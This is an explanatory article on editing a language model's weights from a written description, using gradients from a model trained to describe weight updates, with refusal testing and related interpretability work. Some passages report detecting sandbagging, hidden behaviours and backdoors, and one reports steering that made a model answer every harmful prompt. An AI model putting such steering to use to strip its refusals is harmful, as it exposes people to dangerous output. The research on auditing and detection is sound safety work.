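# Steering a language model with weight gradients from a described behaviour: pruning, refusal rates and effects on reasoning

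## Weights, gradients and the idea of editing by description

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its responses depend on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Qwen3-14B, an openly released model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 14 billion weights. Developers usually change a model's behaviour by training it further on examples of the behaviour they want. Editing by description tries to do this without examples. A person writes a sentence describing the behaviour they want, and a calculation turns that sentence into a change to the weights.

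It takes a minute to write that a model should refuse dangerous requests and still answer harmless ones, or that it should check each intermediate result in a calculation. Collecting several hundred good demonstrations of either takes much longer, and the model may also pick up whatever else the demonstrations share, such as their length or tone. *Imprint Reader* (Chen, Lin and Shao, 2026) proposes a method for editing a model's weights from a written description, without training examples of the target task, and tests it on Qwen3-14B. The method first requires training a helper model on examples covering thousands of facts and behaviours. After that, each new behaviour needs only a sentence describing it.

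### What the usual methods require

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) classifies the established ways of adapting a model by what they change. Prompting changes the input, fine-tuning changes the weights, and steering changes the activations, which are the numbers a network computes between input and output.

Prompting is the obvious choice for someone who has only a sentence describing a behaviour. The sentence is added before the request, and the weights don't change. Prompting needs no training and almost no data, but results vary with the phrasing of the instruction and the order of any examples. The instruction must also accompany every request, taking up part of the limited text a model can process at once.

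Fine-tuning needs demonstrations, or human judgements of which answers are better, plus the computing power to train on them. It usually gives dependable gains on the target task, but it can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses abilities it had before the training.

Steering needs contrasting texts. One early method subtracts the activations for a prompt such as "Hate" from those for its opposite, "Love", and adds the difference to the model's activations as it generates text. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes a version that uses many such pairs. It records the activations at one layer and at the last token of each text, averages the differences between the positive and negative texts, and adds the resulting vector at every token position during generation. Steering is easy to switch off because it doesn't change the weights. But someone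 who has only a description of the behaviour must first write both sides of the contrast and choose the layer.

Other methods also turn text into weights. *vSFT* (2026) uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network. Once trained, it converts a task description into a small weight change with no further training. In weight-space programming, a general-purpose language model reads and writes a network's weights directly from a specification in words, without gradient descent. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) is sceptical of this approach. In its tests, a model that could not run code read weights using local arithmetic and prior guesses, with little sign that it traced how the network works. The paper also cautions that an edit which improves a benchmark may result from search rather than understanding, a concern that applies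 to any method that edits weights.

### Weight matrices and output rows

Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers h, by its matrix W and may add a fixed list b, so that the output is Wh + b. The layer computes each output number from one row of W, multiplying each weight in the row by the matching input number and adding up the products. Real rows have thousands of weights, but a row with only two, (2, −1), would turn the input (3, 1) into 2·3 + (−1)·1 = 5.

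An output row is the set of weights in one matrix that together produce one output coordinate. Chen and colleagues choose rows as the unit of editing for this reason, and because every matrix they want to edit has rows, which lets them compare different methods at the same budget. They consider seven kinds of matrix. Four are in the attention part of the network, which moves information between token positions, and three are in the multilayer perceptron, which processes each position separately. In Qwen3-14B, these matrices have 2,088,960 output rows in total.

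### From a sentence to a gradient

To connect a sentence to these rows, the method measures how well a model's weights fit the sentence, using the negative log-likelihood, or loss. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a complete sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. If the three tokens of a short sentence get 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the sentence has probability 0.1, and its loss, −ln 0.1, is about 2.3. A less probable sentence has a higher loss. The model does not have to generate any text for this calculation.

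The gradient of the loss has one entry for each weight, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases and the others stay fixed. An entry of 0.3 means that raising the weight by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.003. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, computes all the entries in one backward pass. Ordinary training then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process for many batches of examples.

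A weight update is the weights after some training minus the weights before it. When the training consists of plain gradient steps, the update is the sum of those steps. It has one entry for each of the model's weights, so a full update takes a lot of storage and a lot of compute to produce.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the usual remedy. *LoRA* (2021) hypothesises that the changes a model needs for a new task have a simple structure, so it freezes the original matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A. If the original matrix is d by k, B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is far smaller than d or k. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix and a rank of 16, training adjusts 160,000 numbers and leaves the original 25 million unchanged (own arithmetic). Chen and colleagues build their updates in this form.

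A weight update and a steering vector have more in common than their names suggest. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write both as changes to the same layer formula:

output = (W + m·ΔW)h + (b + m·Δb)

Here m sets the strength of the intervention. Steering alters only b, so it adds the same vector whatever the input. LoRA alters W, and the effect of a change to W depends on h. Editing a row of W can therefore change the output a great deal for some inputs and not at all for others.

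### Pruning and the first-order estimate

The simplest edit to a row is to remove it. Pruning means setting chosen weights to zero, and engineers developed it to make networks smaller and reduce the computation needed to run them. The difficulty is choosing which weights to remove, because testing each removal separately would take far too long. *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026) briefly reviews the faster methods. Early work estimated the damage from second derivatives of the loss, which took too much computation for large networks. Others removed the weights with the smallest absolute values. Molchanov and colleagues then estimated the damage from the gradient alone, and many later methods have followed them.

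This first-order estimate says that a small change in the weights changes the loss by roughly

Δloss ≈ ⟨gradient, Δweights⟩

where the brackets stand for an inner product: multiply each entry of the gradient by the change in its weight, then add the results. For a single weight w set to zero, the change is −w and the estimate becomes −w times its gradient entry. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, use this form to select weights for pruning. They also show that, at this level of approximation, the predicted effects of removing several weights simply add up, so the estimate for a whole row is the sum over its weights.

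If the loss on a sentence has the gradient (0.3, 0.1) for the row (2, −1) used earlier, zeroing the row changes the weights by (−2, 1). The estimated change in loss is 0.3·(−2) + 0.1·1 = −0.5, which would make the sentence about 1.65 times as probable. A small step of −0.35 times the gradient instead changes the weights by (−0.105, −0.035), for an estimated change in loss of 0.3·(−0.105) + 0.1·(−0.035) = −0.035. By these estimates, zeroing the row lowers the loss about fourteen times as much as the small step.

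That comparison may be unreliable, because a gradient gives the slope of the loss only at the present weights, and the slope can change as the weights move. Shapira and colleagues write out the next term of the approximation, which depends on curvature (the rate at which the slope changes) and grows with the square of the distance moved. Zeroing the row moves the weights about twenty times as far as the small step does, so if curvature is equal in every direction, this term is about 400 times as large. The table assumes a curvature of 0.4, which is invented for illustration, like the rest of the example.

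| | Zeroing the row | Step of −0.35 × gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Weights afterwards | (0, 0) | (1.895, −1.035) |
| First-order estimate | −0.5 | −0.035 |
| Curvature term | +1.0 | about +0.002 |
| Estimated change in the loss | +0.5 | about −0.033 |

With this curvature, removing the row makes the sentence less probable, the opposite of the first-order estimate, while the estimate for the small step barely changes. After the small step, the row's output for the input (3, 1) falls from 5 to 4.65, and its output for (1, −3) stays at exactly 5. The zeroed row outputs 0 for every input.

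Individual scores may not predict the effect of removing many weights together. Shapira and colleagues point out that two weights with small scores can have a large joint effect, for instance when either can compensate for the loss of the other, and that two weights with large scores can be partly redundant. The estimate can also be inaccurate when only a few weights are removed, since the loss may curve sharply along those weights. The team therefore uses the estimate only to choose weights, and reports effects measured after setting them to zero.

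Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern by experiment. They varied the strength of steering vectors, LoRA updates and local weight edits, and measured how strongly each model preferred an answer showing a given trait to its opposite. The preference grew in proportion to the strength while the strength was small, then levelled off. The models wrote the most coherent, relevant text near zero strength and did worse on either side. The experiments compared pairs of answers rather than measuring the loss of a description, but they give some reason to trust linear estimates more for small edits than for large ones.

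A step of −0.35 times the gradient is small in the example because the gradient is small. With a gradient of (30, 10), the same factor would move the row by (−10.5, −3.5), much further than removing the row would. Small steps on thousands of rows can also add up to a large change in the model.

### Refusals, over-refusals and garbled text

A lower loss on a sentence does not show that a model behaves differently, so the edited model is also tested on prompts, and much of this testing concerns refusals. A safety-trained model normally declines harmful requests, and the refusal rate is the share of harmful prompts whose answers count as refusals. Over-refusal is declining a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a stuck computer process, perhaps because it contains an alarming word. The rates of refusal and over-refusal should be reported together, because a model that declined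 everything would have a perfect refusal rate but be useless.

Garbled output complicates the measurement of both refusal and compliance. An edit can damage a model so badly that it produces unreadable text. Xu and colleagues give an invented example, a restaurant review that reads "food food wonderful ??? service 19% ##". Such an answer to a harmful prompt is neither a refusal nor help. A model might refuse 60 of 100 harmful prompts and comply with 40 before an edit, then refuse 50, comply with 30 and produce gibberish for 20 afterwards. Both rates have fallen by ten points because the edit partly broke the model. Chen and colleagues therefore put garbled answers in a separate category.

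### The chain from description to behaviour

The procedure starts with a target description, a sentence phrased as a report of what some training has done, such as "The update taught me to refuse unsafe or dangerous requests". The Imprint Reader, a copy of Qwen3-14B that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned to describe weight updates, assigns this sentence a probability, and the negative logarithm of that probability is the score. Backpropagation computes the gradient of the score with respect to the Reader's weights. Each of these weights has a counterpart in the original Qwen3-14B, so the editing method, MetaEdit, can use the gradient to choose a small fraction of the original model's output rows. It then either sets those rows to zero or shifts them slightly against the gradient. The edited model answers test prompts without seeing the description, and the researchers count its refusals, correct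 solutions or successful uses of software tools.

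## Training a model to describe a weight change

The Reader's score for a sentence can guide an edit only if the Reader has learned to connect changes in weights with their effects. Chen and colleagues teach it to do this using thousands of weight updates whose contents they know in advance. They make each update by fine-tuning a temporary copy of Qwen3-14B on a single fact or habit. They then add the update to the Reader's weights and train the Reader to describe that fact or habit.

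### Building updates with known contents

Each item starts from one sentence that states either a fact or a habit in the model's answers. An invented example of a habit is giving a rough estimate before an exact figure. Eight question-and-answer pairs then demonstrate the habit. One question might ask what a trip will cost and another how far away the Moon is, and each answer opens with an estimate. The questions must not mention or hint at the habit. For a fact, the eight pairs are different wordings of the same question and answer.

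Chen and colleagues used the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash to extract facts from eight collections of questions, including Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA. An audit cut the 14,851 candidate facts to 9,148 by removing malformed text and numbers that mattered only to one exercise. The behaviours came from a synthetic catalogue of 10,000 tendencies in seven categories, ranging from surface style to habits of reasoning and social persona. The researchers accepted eight demonstrations for each of 9,973 tendencies.

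For each item, they fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the eight pairs for 64 steps, using LoRA with a rank picked pseudo-randomly from 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256. Below, θ₀ denotes the original weights and Δθₖ the update from item k.

The researchers then check that the training worked. They keep a fact only if the model could answer the question after the training but not before, and a behaviour only if the update produces the intended tendency. These checks removed 451 facts and 495 behaviours, so a wrong description from the Reader can't be explained by an update that taught the model nothing. An update may still contain more than its label describes, since eight answers can share a length, a tone or a subject, and the Reader gets no credit for describing those.

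Chen and colleagues set aside 100 of the remaining facts and 100 of the remaining behaviours for testing, and trained the Reader on 8,592 of each. The test items come from the same collections and catalogue as the training items, so they measure performance on new items of familiar kinds.

### Mounting an update and scoring the true description

Because the Reader starts as a copy of the original model, mounting is ordinary addition, entry by entry. If θ_R stands for the Reader's weights,

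mounted weights = θ_R + Δθₖ

With the update in place, the researchers ask the combined model to describe the change. The question specifies the form of the answer but not its content, as in "summarize the knowledge change you just experienced". They draw it from a pool of 224 such questions, independently of the item, so knowing the question doesn't help in guessing the item. Chen and colleagues write this requirement as I(M; K) = 0, where I(M; K) is the mutual information between the question M and the item K. If a question mentioned costs or distances, the Reader could guess from the wording and ignore the weights.

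The readout loss is the negative log-likelihood of the true description k, given the question m and the mounted weights:

L = −ln p(k | m, θ_R + Δθₖ)

The researchers use the gradient of this loss to adjust θ_R, leave the mounted update unchanged, and remove the update before the next round.

The researchers don't show the Reader the eight question-answer pairs, so the mounted weights are its only source of information about the item. Each item comes with a different update while θ_R carries over, which should favour a general skill over memory of any one update. The researchers train all of the Reader's weights, using batches of 64 examples. One pass through the data includes each item four times and takes 1,432 steps. The main results use a version trained for 2,800 steps, almost two passes.

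An identity from Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, helps to explain why mounting might work. Write A for everything the Reader's training has changed, so that θ_R = θ₀ + A. Then

(θ₀ + A) + Δθₖ = (θ₀ + Δθₖ) + A

The left side is the Reader with an update mounted, and the right side is the fine-tuned model, with its new fact or habit, after A is added. The two are the same network. The update therefore takes part in computing the description, much as it does in computing the new behaviour, and the Reader never takes it as input in the form of a list of numbers.

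The match with ordinary fine-tuning is imperfect because the researchers build every update on θ₀ and then add it to θ_R, which moves further from θ₀ during training. A layer's response to an update also depends on the inputs from the layers below it, and A changes those inputs too.

### Updates with nothing to describe

A quarter of each 64-example batch consists of controls, so that the Reader does not learn to report a fact or habit for every update. In eight examples the mounted update is zero, and the correct answer is that no new fact or tendency is present. In another eight, the researchers mount random noise generated without reference to any item and train the Reader to report nothing specific. They gradually raise the weight of both controls in the loss over the first 1,432 steps.

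The loss on the controls fell quickly, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the fixed pattern of the correct answers. They do not report how often the trained Reader, when generating its own text, correctly states that a control update contains nothing. Random noise is also easy to recognise, because real training leaves structured changes in the weights. A model could learn to tell the two apart without being able to interpret any real update, so low loss on these controls is weak evidence that the Reader would decline to describe a real update it could not interpret.

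### How often the Reader is right

The Reader wrote 100 descriptions of each of the 200 test updates, sampled with some randomness. A separate language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, judged whether each description conveyed the complete target. It accepted paraphrases and rejected descriptions that got the topic right but omitted a qualifier, or that added an invented detail that changed the meaning.

At least one of the 100 descriptions passed for 2% of the facts and 16% of the behaviours. With only 100 updates of each kind, the 95% confidence intervals, calculated for this report, are about 0.6% to 7% for facts and 10% to 24% for behaviours.

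A single description is less reliable than these figures might suggest. With 16 successful updates, anywhere from 16 to 1,600 of the 10,000 descriptions that the Reader wrote for behaviours could be correct (own arithmetic), and Chen and colleagues don't give the number. Someone using the Reader on an unknown update would also have no way to tell the correct description from the other 99.

Some successes may be lucky guesses, because many habits in the catalogue are probably common and, with 100 attempts, a broad description could match one by chance. Chen and colleagues do not report grading the same descriptions against the targets of other updates, which would show how often this happens. Facts are much harder to guess because the judge requires the right subject, relation and value together, and this may explain part of the difference between 2% and 16%.

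The training curves suggest that the Reader may also have memorized many of its 8,592 training facts. By the end of training, its loss on those facts was lower than on either control, so it gave their true descriptions high probability. But it almost never produced the true description of a new fact. The two measures are not directly comparable, because writing freely is harder than predicting the next token of a known sentence.

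### The swap test

Chen and colleagues also ran a test that does not depend on what the Reader writes. They fixed a question and a true description, then measured the loss on that description with the matching update applied, with no update, and with an update built for another item of the same type. They used all 200 test items, with four questions each. Losses are measured in nats (natural-logarithm units) per token.

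| Comparison at step 2,800 | Average difference in loss |
|---|---|
| Matching update against no update | 0.2227 lower |
| Mismatched update against no update | 0.0972 lower |
| Matching update against mismatched update | 0.1255 lower |

Mounting the right update makes the true description more probable, but mounting the wrong one also raises its probability. About 44% of the gain (0.0972 of 0.2227, own arithmetic) is not specific to the update, and the other 56% depends on mounting the right one. This specific part was positive at all 12 checkpoints tested, from step 600 onwards.

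The controls in training probably account for some of the shared 44%. They train the Reader to output that nothing has changed when no update is mounted, which makes every description of a change less likely. Any real update moves the Reader away from that output, whatever the update contains.

The specific part is real but small: 0.1255 nats per token, which makes each token about 13% more probable on average. Over a description of 20 tokens, this adds up to 2.5 nats (3.6 bits), or a factor of about 12 in probability (own arithmetic). Picking out one item from 100 takes 6.6 bits. The average also pools facts with behaviours. The Reader describes behaviours far more often than facts, so the likelihoods may differ between them too, and behaviours are what matter for editing.

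### Other models that describe weight changes

Goel and colleagues train a LoRA adapter instead of a complete Reader. In one experiment, each update gives a model a hidden favourite topic, such as the NBA, which appears in its answers only after a secret code. The adapter learns to answer one fixed question about what topic the model was trained on. In another experiment, they build each update from 100 invented news stories that share a headline, and the adapter learns to produce that headline. A language model grades the answers from 1 to 5 by how closely they match the correct answer.

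In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extend this approach to larger models and eight categories of behaviour, from harmless quirks to sandbagging (performing below ability on purpose). They add a stage of direct preference optimisation, which trains the adapter to favour accurate reports over inaccurate ones. They also test it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours that they were trained not to confess. Most of the experiments use Llama-3.3-70B, but some use Qwen3-14B, the model the Reader is based on.

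In *From LoRA to Language*, Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) try to recover whole documents from LoRA updates. Developers write skill documents of several hundred words or more to tell a model how to handle a type of task, and sometimes compile them into LoRA updates to save space in the prompt. The team applies such an update to Qwen3-8B and trains a small adapter, the Executing Writer, to reproduce the document.

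| Work and model | Kinds of update in its training | Other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | A correct description within 100 attempts for 2% of facts and 16% of behaviours | Not tested |
| Goel and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 4.76 out of 5 for topics, 4.22 for headlines | 1.25 for the topic adapter on headlines, 1.22 for the headline adapter on topics |
| Shenoy and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | 77.3% and 64.4% correct reports in two experiments | 10.0% correct reports on AuditBench |
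| Swadha and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 39–44% of a document's key instructions | 1–2% from updates trained only on behaviour |

The measures differ too much to rank the methods. A topic of one or two words is much easier to get right than a complete proposition, and the adapter for topics only ever has to name a topic.

On Qwen3-14B, where the comparison is closer to fair, the Reader does far worse, scoring 16% against 77.3% for Shenoy and colleagues. The real gap is larger, because Chen and colleagues allow the Reader 100 attempts while Shenoy and colleagues count individual answers. The size of the updates may explain much of the gap. In two of their categories, Shenoy and colleagues trained each model on between 517 and 10,000 examples, compared with eight for each of the Reader's items, and more examples probably leave a stronger trace of the behaviour. The behaviours Shenoy and colleagues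 trained on also fall into a few well-defined groups, which makes a new one easier to guess.

Goel and colleagues show how much the amount of data matters when the task is narrow. Their average score for topics rose from 1.19 with four training updates to 3.24 with 72 and 4.73 with 1,165, and then levelled off. Chen and colleagues trained on 17,184 updates, but these covered thousands of unrelated facts and habits.

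### Running an update or reading its numbers

All four methods in the table run the update inside a network. The alternative is to give the weights to a language model as input. Swadha and colleagues compared the two approaches directly. They trained an encoder to convert an update's weights into a form that a writing model could use. The writing model recovered 22.7% of the key instructions with the correct update and 22.5% in a control that used another skill's update, so it had learned to write plausible skill documents while ignoring the weights. The Executing Writer fell from about 40% to 1.3–1.5% in the same control, which shows that its text depended on the update.

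Their explanation is that a model which reads the numbers must learn to simulate the network they belong to, whereas running the update lets the network do that computation itself. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) met this difficulty on a small scale in *Weight Oracles*. They fed the weights of tiny transformers, with about 2,000 parameters each, into a 3-billion-parameter language model. When they trained it to predict the output of one block of the tiny network in a single step, accuracy stuck at 45%, the level it could reach without using the weight matrices. Accuracy reached 99% for the full network when they split the calculation into five steps and used ordinary code for the operations between them.

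*LoRAcles* offers some evidence that reading weights directly can work in large models too. Its language models take LoRA weights as input and answer questions about them. The researchers train each LoRA on a small set of documents and then ask about those documents, which makes training data easy to produce because nobody has to design a behaviour. Performance kept improving up to 100,000 LoRAs, about nine times the number of skills Swadha and colleagues used for training. Their encoder may therefore have failed because of too little data or an unsuitable design, rather than a limit on reading weights.

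### False reports

Goel and colleagues train their adapters only on updates that have a topic or headline, so the adapters are never trained to answer that there is nothing to report. Shenoy and colleagues use preference training to discourage invented behaviours, which improved accuracy, but they still report a high rate of false positives. Their adapters often describe behaviours from the training set that the model does not have, especially when applied to the original model.

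The problem is clearest in a test on two models that other researchers had trained to sandbag. The adapter's answers mentioned sandbagging 33.0% of the time for these models and 15.8% for comparable models that did not sandbag. If one model in ten sandbagged, only about 19% of reports of sandbagging would be true (own arithmetic). The difference could still help someone decide which models to examine further.

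The abstract of *LoRAcles* also warns of frequent hallucinations. Swadha and colleagues found that the original document did not support 39% of the instructions in the Executing Writer's text, even though mounting the right update made such a large difference. A method's output can therefore depend on the update and still contain invented content.

Kabra and colleagues include clean networks in their training data, along with networks that have harmless defects such as dead neurons. They test for backdoors, which are hidden responses to a trigger and never appear in the training data. On the simplest kind, the AUROC was 0.93, meaning that a randomly chosen backdoored network received a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one 93% of the time. Catching 94% of these backdoors meant wrongly flagging 20% of the clean networks.

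Chen and colleagues are unusual in training on empty updates and noise. It is unknown whether this has reduced false reports compared with the other methods, because there are no figures for the Reader's free descriptions of such updates.

### Updates unlike the training set

Every method in the table scored much lower on unfamiliar updates. The adapters of Goel and colleagues scored close to the minimum of 1 on each other's task, about as low as models with no adapter. They did better when the form of the update changed than when its subject changed. An adapter trained only on rank-1 updates scored 4.79 on rank-64 updates for Qwen3-4B. On full updates, made without LoRA, the score was 2.75 for Qwen3-4B and 4.58 for Gemma3-4B. None of their five models could recover the secret code that activated a hidden topic, and each got 0 out of 100 correct.

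Shenoy and colleagues obtained better results with more varied training behaviours and a larger model. For Qwen3-14B, going from one category of training behaviour to five raised correct reports on AuditBench from 1.9% to 10.0%, and further categories brought no improvement. On Llama-3.3-70B, an automated investigator using their adapter identified 59% of the hidden behaviours in AuditBench, against 53% with the next-best tool. This figure is not comparable with the 10.0% for Qwen3-14B because the investigator could make ten guesses per model. *LoRAcles* claims the best results on the same benchmark and can describe some behaviours from full updates, but only the most prominent changes.

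In their successful tests, Swadha and colleagues used updates from training that stored the document's text. They also built updates from examples of the skill in use, with the document left out of the training text. These updates carried the skill, since mounting them restored 47–58% of the benefit of having the document in the prompt, but the Executing Writer recovered almost none of their instructions. The Reader's behaviour items are hard in the same way, because the eight demonstrations never state the habit they show. This makes the 16% success rate look less poor, though the Reader has to produce only one sentence and Chen and colleagues trained it on such updates.

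For the same kind of update, Swadha and colleagues also had an AI agent compare the original and modified models on real tasks and write down the differences. In a text-based household game, the agent's instructions raised the original model's success rate from 25% to 58%. Instructions from an agent given an unrelated update raised it to 52%, because that agent could work out good household play on its own. When the update contained arbitrary formatting conventions that nobody could guess, instructions from the right update produced exact matches in 21% of cases, and instructions from a wrong one produced none. Correct descriptions of guessable behaviour, including the Reader's more common habits, are therefore weak evidence that a method extracts information from the weights.

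### Whether a poor describer can give a useful gradient

MetaEdit needs only a gradient for a sentence that a person supplies, which is much easier to get from the Reader than a correct description. Suppose the Reader gives a particular 20-token description a probability of one in a million when a mismatched update is mounted. With the gain from the swap test, the matching update would raise this to about one in 80,000 (own arithmetic). The Reader would still almost certainly fail to produce the sentence in 100 attempts, but its loss on the sentence would be lower with the matching update.

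Swadha and colleagues found that a model's loss can depend clearly on the weights while its free writing remains poor. They trained a writer on updates made from behaviour alone. Its loss on the document was 0.7 nats per token lower with the right update than with a wrong one, more than five times the Reader's 0.1255, but it still recovered only about 7% of the instructions.

The swap test also gives some indirect support for using the gradient. By the first-order estimate, mounting a small update changes the loss on a description by the inner product of the gradient and the update. If the estimate holds for the Reader's test updates, the lower loss with the matching update means that a description's gradient tends to point away from the update that taught the behaviour. A step against the gradient would then move the weights partly in that update's direction. Chen and colleagues could check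 this by computing the inner products for their 200 test updates, but they do not report doing so. The estimate may not hold because each update is the sum of 64 training steps and may be too large.

Even if the estimate holds, there are two reasons for doubt. Part of the gradient probably raises the likelihood of any positive description, as a mismatched update does, and this part would point the same way whether the target was more refusal or less. An edit also differs in form from anything in the Reader's training, because it changes a small fraction of the output rows, while a LoRA update generally changes every row of each matrix it modifies.

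Another difficulty is that the loss measures only what the Reader says it learned. Some weights may affect whether the Reader says it learned to refuse without affecting whether it refuses. Following a gradient that favoured these weights would lower the loss but barely change the model's behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues found that adding one fixed vector at a single layer of Qwen3-14B more than doubled the rate of correct self-reports, so a small change can alter how a model describes its behaviour. The gradient could still be useful despite the Reader's low accuracy, and the swap test makes this plausible but does not prove it.

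## From the description's score to a gradient for the original model

After training the Reader, Chen and colleagues hold it and the target description fixed and use a single gradient to calculate which small update would make the description more probable. They then apply that update to the original model.

### The gradient with respect to an update

Write b for the target description, m for a neutral question about recent training, and δ for any update mounted on the Reader. The loss of the description is then

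ℓ(δ) = −ln p(b | m, θ_R + δ)

where θ_R again stands for the Reader's weights. An edit is itself a small update, so the useful quantity is the rate at which ℓ changes as δ moves away from zero.

Mounting is addition, so the loss depends on θ_R and δ only through their sum. Raising one entry of δ by 0.001 produces the same network as raising the matching entry of θ_R by 0.001, and therefore the same loss. The two gradients are equal when nothing is mounted:

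∇_δ ℓ(0) = ∇_θ [−ln p(b | m, θ)] at θ = θ_R

Suppose a model has a single weight of 3, and its loss on some sentence is (weight − 5)². Mounting δ adds it to the weight, so the loss becomes (3 + δ − 5)². At δ = 0, the gradient of this loss with respect to δ is −4, the same as the gradient of the original loss with respect to the weight. If mounting multiplied the weight by 1 + δ instead, the gradient with respect to δ would be −12, not −4.

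Because of this equality, editing a model doesn't require building or mounting an update. One backward pass through the Reader, with m as the question and b as the answer, gives the gradient g. To first order, a small update δ changes the loss by ⟨g, δ⟩, which measures how well the update fits the description. Among updates of the same small size, the one pointing along −g lowers the loss most. A signed edit adds part of that update to the original model, so the weights on the chosen rows become θ₀ − αg, where α sets the step size.

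The formula uses a single question, m. A different question would give a somewhat different gradient, and Chen and colleagues do not report how much the choice matters.

### Moving the gradient to the original model

Each entry of g has a matching weight in the original model. The Reader began as an exact copy of that model, and fine-tuning normally adjusts neurons in place, so a given row probably has a similar function in both. Matching shapes alone would not ensure this. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connecting weights, gives a network with identical outputs, but a gradient computed on that network would apply to the wrong rows of the original. Training could change every weight in the Reader for 2,800 steps, and there are no figures for how much the rows changed.

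The method computes the gradient at θ_R but applies it at θ₀, and the training data give a reason for this. The Reader learned to describe what each update taught the original model, not the Reader itself. If it had learned to do this perfectly, its score for a small update would reflect the update's effect on the original model, and the original would be the right place to apply −αg.

The Reader is far from perfect, and its gradient also depends on the text it was processing. For one matrix, backpropagation computes the gradient of row r as a sum over token positions t:

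g_r = Σ e_{t,r} h_t

Here h_t is the layer's input at position t, and e_{t,r} is the rate at which the loss changes with output coordinate r at that position. Each row's gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the inputs that reached the layer while the Reader processed the question and the description. If the original model later feeds the same layer an input x, the signed edit changes that row's output by

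−α Σ e_{t,r} ⟨h_t, x⟩

In the two-weight example in the first section, the gradient (0.3, 0.1) is 0.1 times the input (3, 1), so the small step changed the output for (3, 1) but not for (1, −3).

An edited row can thus respond to a harmful request only if the original model's activations on that request overlap with the Reader's activations on a sentence about refusing. Some overlap is likely because both texts concern danger, but one is a user's request and the other is a first-person answer to a question about training. Chen and colleagues do not measure the overlap. Pruning doesn't depend on it in the same way, because the gradient only helps to choose the rows, and zeroing a row removes its output for every input.

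### The pull toward reporting any change

MetaEdit computes g with nothing mounted, so the target description contradicts the answer that the Reader has learned to give. Let C stand for the event that the Reader's answer reports some change. Since the description is one such answer, its probability splits into two factors:

p(b) = p(C) · p(b | C)

The negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the gradient splits too (own derivation):

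g = ∇[−ln p(C)] + ∇[−ln p(b | C)]

The first term, which favours reporting any change at all, is the same for every description, and only the second depends on what the description says. The gain from mismatched updates in the swap test suggests that the first term is substantial, but that test used complete updates rather than very small ones.

Subtracting the gradient for "refuse less" from the gradient for "refuse more" would cancel the first term, which they share. MetaEdit instead ranks a row lower if its gradient is also large for control sentences, such as a statement that nothing has changed. This helps avoid rows that mainly control whether the Reader reports a change. But a signed edit to the remaining rows still uses all of g, including whatever is left of the shared term.

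The no-change training also leaves the slope at zero in doubt, because it included zero updates and complete ones but no real updates only slightly larger than zero. A Reader that did not respond to updates below a certain size could still pass the swap test, but its gradient at zero would be useless for editing. Mounting test updates at a tenth or a hundredth of their full strength would show whether the loss starts to fall straight away.

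### Steering through questions about activations

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026) showed, using activations instead of weight updates, that a gradient from a readout can change behaviour. The researchers train a copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, called the decoder, to answer questions about the original model's activations. The training set has 16,732 items. One item might pair activations from a model told to play a pirate with a question about how it will speak. In some items the researchers hide the activations of the instruction itself, so that the decoder can't copy its words.

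To steer the original model, they choose a question and the answer they want. They run the model on ordinary instructions, pass its activations to the decoder, and measure the decoder's loss on the answer. They then backpropagate this loss through the activations to a small LoRA on the original model. They repeat this for many instructions, reading activations from layers 0 to 15 in turn.

The main test uses CrowS-Pairs, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence contains a stereotype and the other is minimally changed to remove it. The model should assign both about the same probability.

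| Method, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Average gap in log-likelihood | Pairs where the stereotype is more likely |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.05 | 64.3% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 3.95 | 67.9% |
| Preference training on labelled sentences | 3.82 | 61.7% |
| Gradient from the decoder | 3.70 | 60.9% |

The decoder's gradient did about as well as preference training on a similar dataset of 2,000 labelled sequences, with overlapping margins of error. The improvement is modest, but the decoder had no training examples from this task. The method also works against safeguards. In another test, the steered model gave harmful answers to all 30 harmful prompts, while the unsteered model gave none.

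These results support the general idea behind MetaEdit more than its particular form. Pan and colleagues run the original model on real instructions, so the gradient reflects activations that help produce its answers. They also correct the edit repeatedly as the model changes. MetaEdit computes its gradient without running the original model and uses it once.

Pan and colleagues also keep the wording of the targets close to the kind of text the decoder learned to produce. They describe the behaviour to the original model in a prompt, ask the decoder 15 fixed questions about the resulting activations, and use the decoder's answers as targets. In MetaEdit, the target descriptions come from outside the Reader, so part of the gradient may reflect phrasing that is unusual for it.

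### Directions that change the answer but not the behaviour

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extend the same approach, which first circulated in 2024, to about a million training examples. They add yes-or-no questions about texts and a task in which the oracle must guess the words before or after the activations it receives. The oracles can sometimes uncover what a model has learned to hide. In one test, where models gave hints about a secret word without stating it, an oracle identified the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. As Karvonen and colleagues warn, the oracles often guess wrongly and answer even when their confidence is low, and a gradient can be computed for those wrong answers too.

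*Dreaming Vectors*, an informal project of about 20 hours, tested what happens when someone follows such gradients for a long time. The author starts with a random vector v and adjusts it for 150 steps until an oracle for Gemma 2 9B IT gives a chosen answer. The loss is

max(0, −ln p(answer | v) − 0.01) + 5(‖v‖ − 1)²

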